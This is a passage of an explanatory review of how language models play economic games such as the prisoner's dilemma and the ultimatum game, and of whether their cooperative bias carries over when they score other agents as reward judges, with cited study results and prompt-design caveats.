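# Cooperative and prosocial bias of chat models in economic games, and what it means when they judge other agents

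## Economic games, and language models as players and judges

An economic game is a small decision problem whose rules specify who moves, what each player may choose, and how much money or how many points each player gets for every combination of choices. Economists and psychologists have used them since the 1950s to study what people do when their own gain conflicts with someone else's. In the last few years, researchers have had language models play the same games by describing the rules in a prompt and asking for a move. Many chat models played more generously than people do, and far more generously than a player who cared only about points would. Models now differ widely, though, and some defect almost every time.

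In an economic game, a language model can be a player, which chooses moves, or a judge, which reads a record of another agent's play and scores it. Most published measurements are of players, but someone who wants to train or grade another agent needs a judge, so it matters in practice whether a model's play is evidence of how it will judge.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without talking. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a common choice. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used them in a battery of 38 games given to 25 models. In each cell below, the first number goes to the player who picks the row.

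| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more either way, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant move. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone.

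The general form uses four letters: T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) add a second condition in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*: 2R > T + S, which gives mutual cooperation the largest total payoff. This game meets it, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

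Affonso puts people's mean cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which players cooperate rather than defect) at about 37%, based on meta-analyses of one-shot experiments. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure for comparison with language models. This is an average over games with quite different payoffs, which affect how often people cooperate. When Gächter and colleagues systematically varied the payoffs across eight games, cooperation ranged from 28% to 49% among students and from 40% to 60% among online workers who played the same games.

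Researchers disagree about which payoffs matter. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and concluded that, in one-shot games, the risk of being the only one to cooperate best explains the variation in cooperation. Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed the 36 games in that dataset that meet both conditions above and found no significant effect of risk, though they acknowledge that the sample is small. In their own experiments, the most consistent influence was how much more players earn from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

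One of the eight games has payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20, which makes it nearly a scaled-up version of the 5-3-1-0 game (dividing by 160 gives 5, 3.1, 1.25 and 0.1). In that game, 38% of student decisions were cooperative, compared with 40% for online workers who played all eight games and 53% for a separate group of online workers who played only that game, once. A model that cooperates half the time is therefore well above the students but about level with the last group. A claim that a model is "more cooperative than humans" needs a margin larger than the gap between these groups.

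### Dividing, contributing and trusting

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money gives nothing. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that 64% of dictators give something and that the average gift is 28.3% of the sum. Giving falls by about half when the dictator's identity is hidden from the experimenter as well as the recipient, so part of the generosity seems to depend on who knows what the dictator gave.

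In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. An offer of 40% does not necessarily come from a sense of fairness. *Social preferences across different populations* points out that most responders reject offers of 20% or less, so a purely greedy proposer who knows this will offer a good deal more. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the split, average giving falls from 40% to 28%, which gives a rough estimate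 of how much of the ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection.

A public goods game is a social dilemma in which each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor smaller than the size of the group and shares it out equally. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave language models a three-player version whose payoffs match an endowment of one unit and a factor of 1.5. Each unit in the pot returns half a unit to every player, so a player who contributes one unit loses half a unit overall, while the group as a whole gains half a unit. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5. A lone free-rider ends with 2 and leaves the contributors with 1 each. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, yet people contribute 37.7% of their endowments on average, according to the meta-analytic figure that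 Affonso reports. They typically start at 40–50% and contribute less in later rounds.

In the trust game, a sender passes some of an endowment to a receiver, the experimenter triples it on the way, and the receiver decides how much to send back. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, and a sender who foresees that sends nothing. Tewolde and colleagues use a simplified version in which both players move at once, but the same reasoning applies. The receiver earns 20 by keeping and 10 by sharing if the sender invests, and 4 against 2 if the sender does not, so keeping is dominant. Once the sender rules out sharing, investing earns 0 and holding back earns 4. Human senders pass on about half of their endowment, and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount, according to Affonso's summary. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) collected 162 replications with more than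 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends significantly on whether the counterpart is simulated, which is relevant when a prompt tells a model that it is playing "another person".

### Repetition

Most of the interesting conduct, and most of what a judge would have to read, comes from games that the same two players repeat. One example is a prisoner's dilemma played for ten rounds, with the number announced beforehand. In round ten, both players should defect because there are no later rounds to influence. Both know this in round nine, so nothing they do then can affect round ten, and they should defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so this argument, called backward induction, predicts defection throughout. Human players instead cooperate early on and less so later, and their cooperation in the final round usually settles between 10%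 and 20%.

The prediction changes if nobody knows which round is the last. Tewolde and colleagues model this with a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. The best-known strategy for such a game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

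Some arithmetic shows when cooperation is the selfish choice against tit-for-tat. Permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, against a steady 3 for cooperation. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which works out to δ ≥ 1/2. A cleverer deviation is to defect once and then cooperate again, taking the punishment. That earns 5 and then 0 where cooperation would have earned 3 and 3, so it fails to pay only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. With at least a two-in-three chance of another round, then, a player who cares about nothing except its own points should cooperate with tit-for-tat throughout.

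A high cooperation rate in a repeated game is weak evidence of a prosocial disposition, meaning a tendency to choose or approve moves that help others but lower the mover's own payoff. One-shot games and announced last rounds are much better tests, because cooperating in them lowers the player's payoff and there is no later round in which others could reward it.

### Cooperation, fairness and forgiveness

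Researchers and commentators often use one word, such as "prosocial" or "nice", for cooperation, fairness and forgiveness. Cooperation raises the players' joint payoff, and fairness makes their payoffs more equal. Forgiveness, in a narrow sense that is easy to count, means cooperating in the round after the other player defected. Defecting in that round is retaliation, so the two rates add up to 100%. By this count tit-for-tat never forgives, although people often call it forgiving because it resumes cooperation as soon as the other player does.

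The games distinguish equality from total payoff. A dictator's gift equalises payoffs and leaves the total unchanged. Rejecting a low ultimatum offer equalises payoffs by leaving both players with nothing. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is as equal as mutual cooperation but yields a third of the total payoff.

Forgiveness can work against fairness. If one player cooperates in the first round and the other defects, the score is 0 to 5. Suppose the defector then cooperates in the second round. If the injured player forgives, each gets 3 points and the score is 3 to 8. If the injured player retaliates, it is 5 to 5. Forgiving gives a larger total (11 against 10), but retaliating splits the points equally and also gives the injured player more, at least if the game stops there. A judge that favours "nice" play might therefore prefer either choice, depending on whether its scores reflect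 the total or the equality of the split.

In Affonso's data, models that cooperated at high rates in the prisoner's dilemma did not make smaller demands in bargaining games. This is some evidence that cooperating and demanding less may be separate tendencies in language models too.

Economists usually write the taste for fairness as a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For two players, with payoff $x_i$ for oneself and $x_j$ for the other,

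$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0).$$

Inequity aversion is a dislike of having either less or more than others. In this model, a player's utility is their own payoff, minus α times the amount by which they are behind, minus β times the amount by which they are ahead. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* calls the first penalty envy and the second guilt. It pools 85 estimates from 26 articles and reports a mean α of 0.426.

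We can apply that number to the ultimatum game. A responder who is offered $s$ out of 10, with $s$ below 5, gets utility $s - \alpha(10 - 2s)$ from accepting and 0 from rejecting. With α at 0.426, the break-even offer is 2.3, so this responder rejects anything under 23% of the total, which is close to what people do.

Under the inequity-aversion formula, defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 5 − 5β and cooperating is worth 3, so a player with β above 0.4 prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so defecting is better for all values of α and β in their usual range (zero or more). Inequity aversion can therefore lead a player to cooperate with a cooperator, but not with an opponent it expects to keep defecting. A model that cooperates in the second case has some other tendency or has misread the game.

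### From chat model to judge

To make a chat model, developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, whether a ruthless negotiator's monologue or a charity appeal. Developers then train it on examples of an assistant following instructions well. After that, people or other models compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a scoring model to those comparisons, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the check can supply the reward. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get a good deal of this last kind of training. All training after the base model is called post-training. Since much of it favours considerate, agreeable answers, it is the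 obvious candidate to explain why a chat model plays generously. Affonso argues for this explanation from differences between developers' models, but concedes that such comparisons cannot identify the cause.

Using a language model as a judge adds another training process, in which the model's scores train a different agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent plays many episodes, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the agent to make the moves that led to high rewards more frequent. Normally the reward comes from the game's own points. A judge is useful when the aim is hard to reduce to points, for instance when the agent should bargain hard without lying. The person training the agent gives the language model scoring instructions and a written trajectory, which is the record of one episode with its states, moves, messages and payoffs. The model returns a number, which the algorithm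 uses as the reward. Kwon and colleagues tried this in 2023. The score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the user's objective, which is what the person training the agent wants it to achieve. The algorithm has access to that objective only through the score, so where the two differ, it trains the agent toward the score.

When a judge's preference for cooperation conflicts with the user's objective, the number of points lost depends on the opponent. Suppose the objective is to win as many points as possible over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the judge gives higher scores the more often the agent cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, defecting throughout earns 14 points, cooperating throughout earns 30, and the best possible plan, defecting only in the last round, earns 32, so the judge's top-ranked plan loses two points. Against an opponent that always cooperates, constant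 defection earns 50 points and constant cooperation earns 30, so the judge's top-ranked plan is the worst one available and loses 20 points.

A model that cooperates in games may or may not favor cooperation when it judges other agents for a user whose objective is to win. The same parameters produce both the moves and the scores, so if post-training has tied words like "cooperate" and "trust" to approval, that tie could show up in either role. But a judge gives up no points of its own, it looks at a finished record instead of an uncertain future, and its instructions can state outright that only the agent's points count. A model might therefore cooperate in nearly every game it plays and still score a ruthless winner correctly. A model that has learned to defect in one-shot games, as all the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested have, might still mark another agent down for defecting.

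## Measuring a model's play in single-decision games

To run a one-shot game with a language model, a researcher only needs to give it a paragraph of rules and ask it to choose. Small changes to that paragraph can shift the result by tens of percentage points, so a published cooperation rate is hard to interpret without the prompt used to measure it.

### Designing the test

A model that has learned to favour the word "cooperate" may pick an option with that name regardless of its payoff. Affonso therefore labels the options J and F, or one of five other letter pairs drawn at random for each trial, and separately shuffles their order. The shuffling is needed because language models often favour a particular letter or position. If the cooperative option always came first, a habit of picking the first option would look like cooperation. With shuffling, the same habit pulls the measured cooperation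 rate toward 50%. A rate near 50% can therefore come from a model that considers the payoffs but has no strong preference between the options, or from one that ignores the payoffs.

Neutral labels do not hide which game it is. Tewolde and colleagues call the moves A0 and A1, but in one response they print, Gemini 3 Flash still identifies the game as a classic prisoner's dilemma and then derives the dominant move. A new story disguises the game better. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presents the dilemma as an investment in "project green" or "project blue". Two green investors get 5 points each, but if only one player invests in blue, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. This kind of disguise comes from experiments with people, who may choose the cooperative option to look good.

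The story in a prompt can also confuse a model. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), six models were told to be either cooperative or selfish, and two of them did roughly the opposite. Qwen3 235B cooperated 80% of the time under the selfish instruction and 7% under the cooperative one, which on its own would make the model look ruthless. The paper's most likely explanation is that the prompt told the original story of two arrested suspects, where "cooperating" with the police is the reverse of cooperating with one's partner.

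A comprehension check guards against some of this. In the green and blue experiment, models took a quiz before play on the rules, anonymity, the kinds of reputation and how players are matched. A quiz on payoffs alone probably wouldn't have caught the Qwen problem, because a model can know every number in the table and still misread whom it should cooperate with. It helps to also ask which move leaves the other player better off. The payoffs need to be varied too. Multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change the dilemma, but in the payoff-scaling experiments it changed how strongly models responded to their instructions.

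Models pick their words partly at random, so experimenters ask the same question many times to estimate how often a model cooperates. If the true cooperation rate is 50%, then 50 independent answers give a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points either way, and 150 answers give about 8. These margins cover only the randomness in answers to one fixed prompt. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, began with 100 repetitions of each prompt and cut them to 50 because the answers hardly varied. When answers vary that little, trying a second wording of the question is more informative than collecting another fifty answers to the first.

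Tewolde and colleagues ask the model for a probability for each move, in whole percentages that add up to 100, and a program then draws a move using those probabilities. Without this step, a model that settles on a 70–30 split might pick the likelier move every time, because language models are bad at acting randomly even when they have worked out that they should.

The most consequential choice is whether to give the model a goal. If researchers tell the model to maximise its own points, a one-shot dilemma has a correct answer, and the test measures whether the model can find it and follow the instruction. Without a goal, the model has to decide how much the other player's points matter, which is closer to what people mean by a disposition. Researchers also often ask the model to answer as a person would. This asks for a prediction about people, which could be accurate whatever the model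 itself would choose.

Telling a model what goal to pursue doesn't always work, at least with older models. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, instructed GPT-3.5 to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish in a one-shot dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, the model still cooperated somewhat in the repeated game when told to be selfish, and more than when told to be competitive.

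### The first results

The most quoted figure still comes from *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024). In tests run in June 2023, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65.4% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In the dictator game, it had €10 to divide and gave away more on average than human participants do. It never kept the full amount, whereas about a third of people do.

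The prisoner's dilemma prompt called the options A and B, asked the model to "pretend that you are a human" and told it not to explain its choice. The 65.4% cooperation rate therefore measures GPT-3.5's imitation of a human player. About 28% of the responses contained no clear choice. If the 65.4% is a share of the clear answers only, then cooperative choices made up 47% of all responses, and the true rate could be between 47% and 75%, depending on what the model would have chosen in the unclear cases. Even 47% is above the human average, so the imitation was poor. Brookins and DeBacker also warn that OpenAI was updating the model continuously, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

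Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues broadened the comparison in a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 play games that measure trust, fairness, risk aversion and cooperation, gave them a Big Five personality questionnaire, and compared the answers with people's. PsyPost reported the findings to the public under the headline *ChatGPT exhibits higher altruism and cooperativeness than the average human*.

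Some open models still cooperate more often than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a condition in which partners change from round to round, so each decision is close to a one-shot game. In that condition, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while the Qwen model cooperated in every round, Gemma in 88% of rounds and Phi in 50%.

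### Ultimatum offers from 7% to 68%

An ultimatum offer shows how much a model is willing to share, while a cooperation rate records only which of two moves it picked. Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model played for itself in half of the prompts and advised a person in the other half. The responder was either a person or another AI. The prompts set no goal and ended with "How much do you propose and why?" or a close variant. In separate prompts, the models named the lowest share that a responder should accept.

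| Model | Mean offer (% of total) | Change per tenfold rise in stakes | Change if the responder is human | Lowest acceptable share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +0.3 | +6.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | +5.7 | −23.6 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1 | −5.1 | +27.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −9.3 | −1.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | −5.5 | +6.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −13.2 | +12.9 | 36.3 |

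The two columns of changes are regression estimates in percentage points. The differences of 0.3 for GPT-5 mini and 1.8 for the larger Llama are too small to distinguish from zero.

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three modes. In the first, the model offers almost nothing, as a purely selfish proposer facing a purely selfish responder would. In the second, it offers about 40–50%, as people do. In the third, which they call altruistic, it offers more than half. Hardly any theory of fairness supports this, since inequity aversion gives a proposer no reason to offer more than half.

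The same model can move between modes as the prompt changes. Four of the six models offered smaller shares when the stakes were higher. The smallest Llama's fitted offer fell from about 83% of $10 to about 44% of $10,000, although the stakes give a proposer no obvious reason to change the percentage. Four models also offered more to a human responder than to an AI, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. Llama 3.3 70B shifted the most. It offered about 92% of a $10 pie when playing for itself against another AI, but recommended about 20% when advising a person in the same position. Someone who tested it only when playing for itself would badly misjudge how it acts for a user.

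The models' explanations make the altruistic label doubtful. In many of them, the model treats rejection as the main danger and recommends a large offer as the safe way to get something. When Mistral advised a person who had $10 to split with an AI, it called keeping $1 and handing over $9 a fair proposition. That is a bad strategy for the proposer, and it need not involve any concern for the responder. In other explanations, the model brings up tit-for-tat in a one-round game or describes an altruistic split as a Nash equilibrium. Araujo and Uhlig caution that such explanations don't reliably reveal how a model reached its offer, but the explanations do show that an offer of 90% can come from confusion as easily as from generosity.

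The paper also estimates how much money the proposer forgoes. It assumes that a human responder accepts 25% or more, and that an AI responder accepts whatever the same model named as its own minimum. The proposer's best possible payoff is then everything above that threshold, and the forgone share is

$$\frac{\text{best possible payoff} - \text{actual payoff}}{\text{best possible payoff}},$$

where the actual payoff is zero if the offer falls below the threshold. Against a person, the best possible payoff is 75% of the pie. An even split earns 50% and so forgoes a third. An offer of 20% forgoes everything, because the measure counts it as rejected.

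By this measure, Llama 3.3 70B forgoes about 96% when it plays for itself against an AI, because it gives nearly everything away. GPT-5 mini forgoes only 8% in the same setting but 60% against people, mainly because the assumed human responder rejects its offers, which are on average the lowest of the six models. Araujo and Uhlig read the generally larger losses against humans as possible evidence that training for politeness has gone too far, but that can't explain GPT-5 mini's losses. When GPT-5 mini advises a person playing against an AI, it offers about 1% and forgoes 96%, which is only possible if most of its offers fall below even the tiny minimum it named itself. A large forgone payoff therefore indicates poor bargaining, but one has to look at the offers to see whether the model offered too much or too little.

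### Removing the responder's veto

A model that makes large ultimatum offers only to avoid rejection should give less in the dictator game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models in both games. They used five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, with and without some initial wealth, and collected 150 answers in each condition.

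Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) gave more to a recipient who could not refuse than to one who could reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure of strategic reasoning.

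The wording of the prompts may have contributed. Both include a statement that the smallest possible offer leaves the proposer with the most money. The ultimatum prompt adds a long explanation of why a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that accepts this explanation has no reason to offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, and the extra argument for a low offer could push its offer below its dictator gift. The result therefore shows that these models didn't treat the veto as a threat under these instructions, but it is weaker evidence that they can't understand such a threat.

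Polachek and colleagues copied the passage arguing for greed from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India. Andersen and colleagues wrote it to draw out low offers so they could see how responders react to them. It worked, and their proposers offered 19% on average, less than half the usual 40%. Average ultimatum offers were 45% for GPT-5.1, 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-4o and 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only GPT-5.1 would count as generous against the usual human figure, and only slightly. The villagers are a fairer comparison because they read nearly the same instructions. All five models offered well above the villagers' 19%, which suggests that an argument for greed had less effect on these models than on people. Three other models offered less than the villagers did, with averages of 6% for Kimi K1.5, 4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2%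 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Every prompt in this experiment also opened with an instruction to respond "as if you are human". A second version of the ultimatum prompt repeated that instruction just before the answer, and this alone raised offers in seven of the ten models. So none of the figures cleanly measures how a model plays when it hasn't been asked to imitate people.

DeepSeek-R1 is the easiest of the ten models to interpret because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. As dictator, it almost always gave nothing. As proposer, its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered more, and it reasoned explicitly about how little it could offer without being rejected. This is the pattern expected from strategic self-interest. In one printed example with 20 rupees to divide, its reasoning cites "studies" in which people reject unfair offers and proposers tend to offer 30–40%. The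 model was therefore drawing on published literature about the game, which is a problem for any test that uses a famous game in its textbook form.

### What a fitted fairness parameter means

The Fehr–Schmidt formula's two penalties, α for being behind and β for being ahead, can describe both sides of the ultimatum game. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimated them for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. Gemma divided pools of 2 to 10 units in whole-number offers, 100 times for each configuration. As responder, it accepted almost any positive offer. The estimates were 0.454 for α and 0.542 for β.

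Giving away one unit lowers the proposer's payoff by one and narrows the gap between the players by two, which the formula counts as a gain of 2β. With β at 0.542, that gain is 1.08, slightly more than the unit given up, so the proposer should keep giving until the split is even. With β below 0.5, it should give only enough for the responder to accept. Gemma's offers fit the first case, averaging 46–48% of the pool in versions of the game that gave the players a gender.

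The value of α doesn't fit so well. By the same break-even rule as before, accepting $s$ out of $N$ units, with $s$ less than half, shows only that

$$\alpha \le \frac{s}{N - 2s}.$$

If Gemma accepts 1 unit out of 10, its α is at most 0.125. A responder with an α of 0.454 would reject anything below about 2.4 units. The published estimate of 0.454 is probably due in part to the small pools, where whole-number offers can't be very unfair. In a pool of 4, for example, accepting 1 unit is consistent with any α up to 0.5. The estimate is slightly above the pooled human mean of 0.426 in the meta-analysis cited earlier, although Corazzini and colleagues describe it as well below the human range, which they put at 0.6–1.0. Gemma's acceptance of nearly every offer is better evidence of a low α than the fitted estimate is.

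People usually have a larger α than β, meaning they mind being behind more than being ahead. Gemma has the reverse pattern. As proposer, it gives up money to make the split equal, but as responder it accepts one unit from a proposer who kept nine rather than give up that unit to punish them. Its generosity therefore also benefits players who treat it badly.

The estimate of β may overstate Gemma's "guilt", because Corazzini and colleagues took it from ultimatum offers, where fear of rejection can also raise what a proposer gives. Gemma would accept a low offer itself, but it may still predict that others would reject one. Dictator gifts would have separated guilt from fear of rejection, because the recipient can't reject them.

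### When every recent model defects

Recent models showed none of this generosity in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four one-shot social dilemmas. The recent models all defected, in most cases 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, but it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

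The prompts explain much of this. Each one includes the instruction "Your objective is to maximize your total points received in the game", which makes defecting the correct move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues chose this instruction deliberately, because they were testing whether mechanisms such as repetition and contracts can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Their results show that recent models recognise a dominant move and follow an instruction to be selfish, but not how the same models play without that instruction.

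The recent models were evidently responding to the payoffs, because a habit of choosing by position can't explain the result. In the prisoner's dilemma prompt, A0 is the cooperative move and A1 the selfish one. In the traveler's dilemma, another of the four dilemmas, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and the player with the lower number wins a bonus at the other's expense. There A0 stands for 2, the most selfish choice, and the recent models still mostly undercut.

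Comparing the same models across experiments gives a rough idea of how much the prompt matters. Affonso's data also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but the prompt sets no goal and the prisoner's dilemma lasts ten announced rounds. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in roughly 70% of its decisions and Gemini 3 Flash in 57%. Model generation can't explain the difference between experiments, since the models are the same.

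The number of rounds can probably explain the difference between the two benchmarks for Gemini. In Affonso's benchmark, the Gemini 3 models cooperated for much of the game but always defected in round ten, when no later rounds remained. This matches their play in the other benchmark's one-shot game. The Claude results are harder to explain this way. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56–59% of the time in the last round, although they had nothing to gain from it. If Sonnet 4.5 behaves like these models, something other than the number of rounds must have reduced its cooperation to nearly zero, and the sentence about maximising points is the leading candidate.

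Tewolde and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 with some reasoning switched on, and they used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which make mutual cooperation worth twice as much as mutual defection instead of three times as much. Payoffs shift human cooperation by only about 20 percentage points, so they are unlikely to take a model from 70% to zero on their own. The decisive test would be to run the same one-shot prompt with and without the sentence. Affonso preregistered a set of goal framings but didn't run them at scale.

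Model generation also matters. In the benchmark, GPT-4o received the same instruction as the other models and still cooperated about half the time. At least some of its cooperation under a selfish goal was bad play rather than kindness. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it worked out that one move was dominant, then submitted a random mixture anyway to "stay unpredictable". Older models' high cooperation rates elsewhere may include similar errors, which is one reason to ask models to explain their moves.

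Models can defect even when the prompt doesn't tell them to be selfish. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game without any explicit goal. In the neutral version, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 0.7% of the time and Qwen3 235B never did. The most cooperative model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cooperated 34% of the time. These rates average over opponents that always cooperate and opponents that always defect, and over games with and without a threat of elimination, so they aren't one-shot rates.

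The choice of game also affects how cooperative a model appears, and not always in the same direction. All nine of Backmann and colleagues' models cooperated more in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-4o did the opposite for Tewolde and colleagues. A likely reason is that Backmann and colleagues let players contribute any part of their endowment. When they counted only full contributions as cooperative, GPT-4o's score dropped markedly, so it had often contributed only part. Tewolde and colleagues' version has three players instead of two and offers only two moves, contributing or not. A model that tends to contribute part of its endowment when it can will look cooperative in Backmann and colleagues' game but selfish in this one.

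### The story around the payoffs

Backmann and colleagues tested what happens when the cooperative move is also the ethical one. Besides the neutral version, they wrote three stories. In the first, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the second, two companies that build language models can respect their users' privacy or violate it to get ahead. In the third, two makers of a household cleaner choose between a safe formula and a cheaper one that harms the environment.

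In the privacy story, for example, two companies compete for 100 new users. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and only 60 users sign up, so each company gets 30. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. When its rival violates privacy, a company gets 5 fewer users by respecting it than by violating it too.

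| Model | Cooperation, neutral version (%) | Cooperation, moral stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

The table averages over both games. In public goods games, it counts the share of the endowment that the model contributed.

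Every model cooperated more when the story included a moral reason to, and earned less as a result. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose the most, by 48 points, and its payoff fell from 80% to 32% of the range between the worst and the best it could have earned. Qwen3 235B barely changed and kept more than 90% of what was available. The stories also changed the gaps between models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are indistinguishable in the neutral version but almost 20 points apart in the moral ones, so a user could not have learned from a neutral test which of them gives up more money for a principle.

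Most models cooperated most in the contract story, less in the environmental one and least in the privacy one. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters more than the harm, since the contract is between partners and the other stories are about competitors. The order would be odd if the models were weighing harm, because breaking the contract hurts only one business partner, while the other two offences hurt people outside the game. A player who cares only about the two companies' combined total also has less reason to cooperate in the privacy game, because the companies share all of the users between them whether one violates privacy or neither does.

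When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their prompts three times each and ran them with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation changed by only 1.8 points on average. The models were responding to the story's content rather than its exact wording. The cooperation rate under a moral story therefore partly measures a model's attitude to contracts, privacy or pollution. Only the neutral version comes close to isolating how much weight the model gives to the other player's payoff.

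## Measuring a model's play in repeated games

A model that cooperates in half of its rounds may be choosing at random, copying an opponent who cooperates half the time, or cooperating for five rounds and then defecting for five. These strategies have the same average cooperation rate, but a partner would experience each very differently.

### Three rates behind the average

Conditional rates separate these players. Let $p_C$ be how often a model cooperates in the round after the other player cooperated, and $p_D$ how often it cooperates in the round after the other player defected, which is its forgiveness rate. From round two onwards, the model's cooperation rate is

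$$s\,p_C + (1-s)\,p_D,$$

where $s$ is the share of rounds that follow a cooperative move by the other player. For a model that flips a coin, both rates are 50%. For tit-for-tat, $p_C$ is 100% and $p_D$ is zero. Since $s$ depends on the opponents, a model's average can rise or fall without any change in how it responds to them.

A grim trigger player cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. Its $p_D$ is zero, like that of tit-for-tat. The two differ in $p_C$, because the grim trigger player keeps defecting after the opponent returns to cooperation.

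The other useful measure is the cooperation rate in an announced last round, where cooperation is plainly unrewarded. Some experiments don't announce the last round. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), for instance, a game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt mentions only a good chance that it will continue. That design still suits the study of how a model reasons about an opponent.

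### Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

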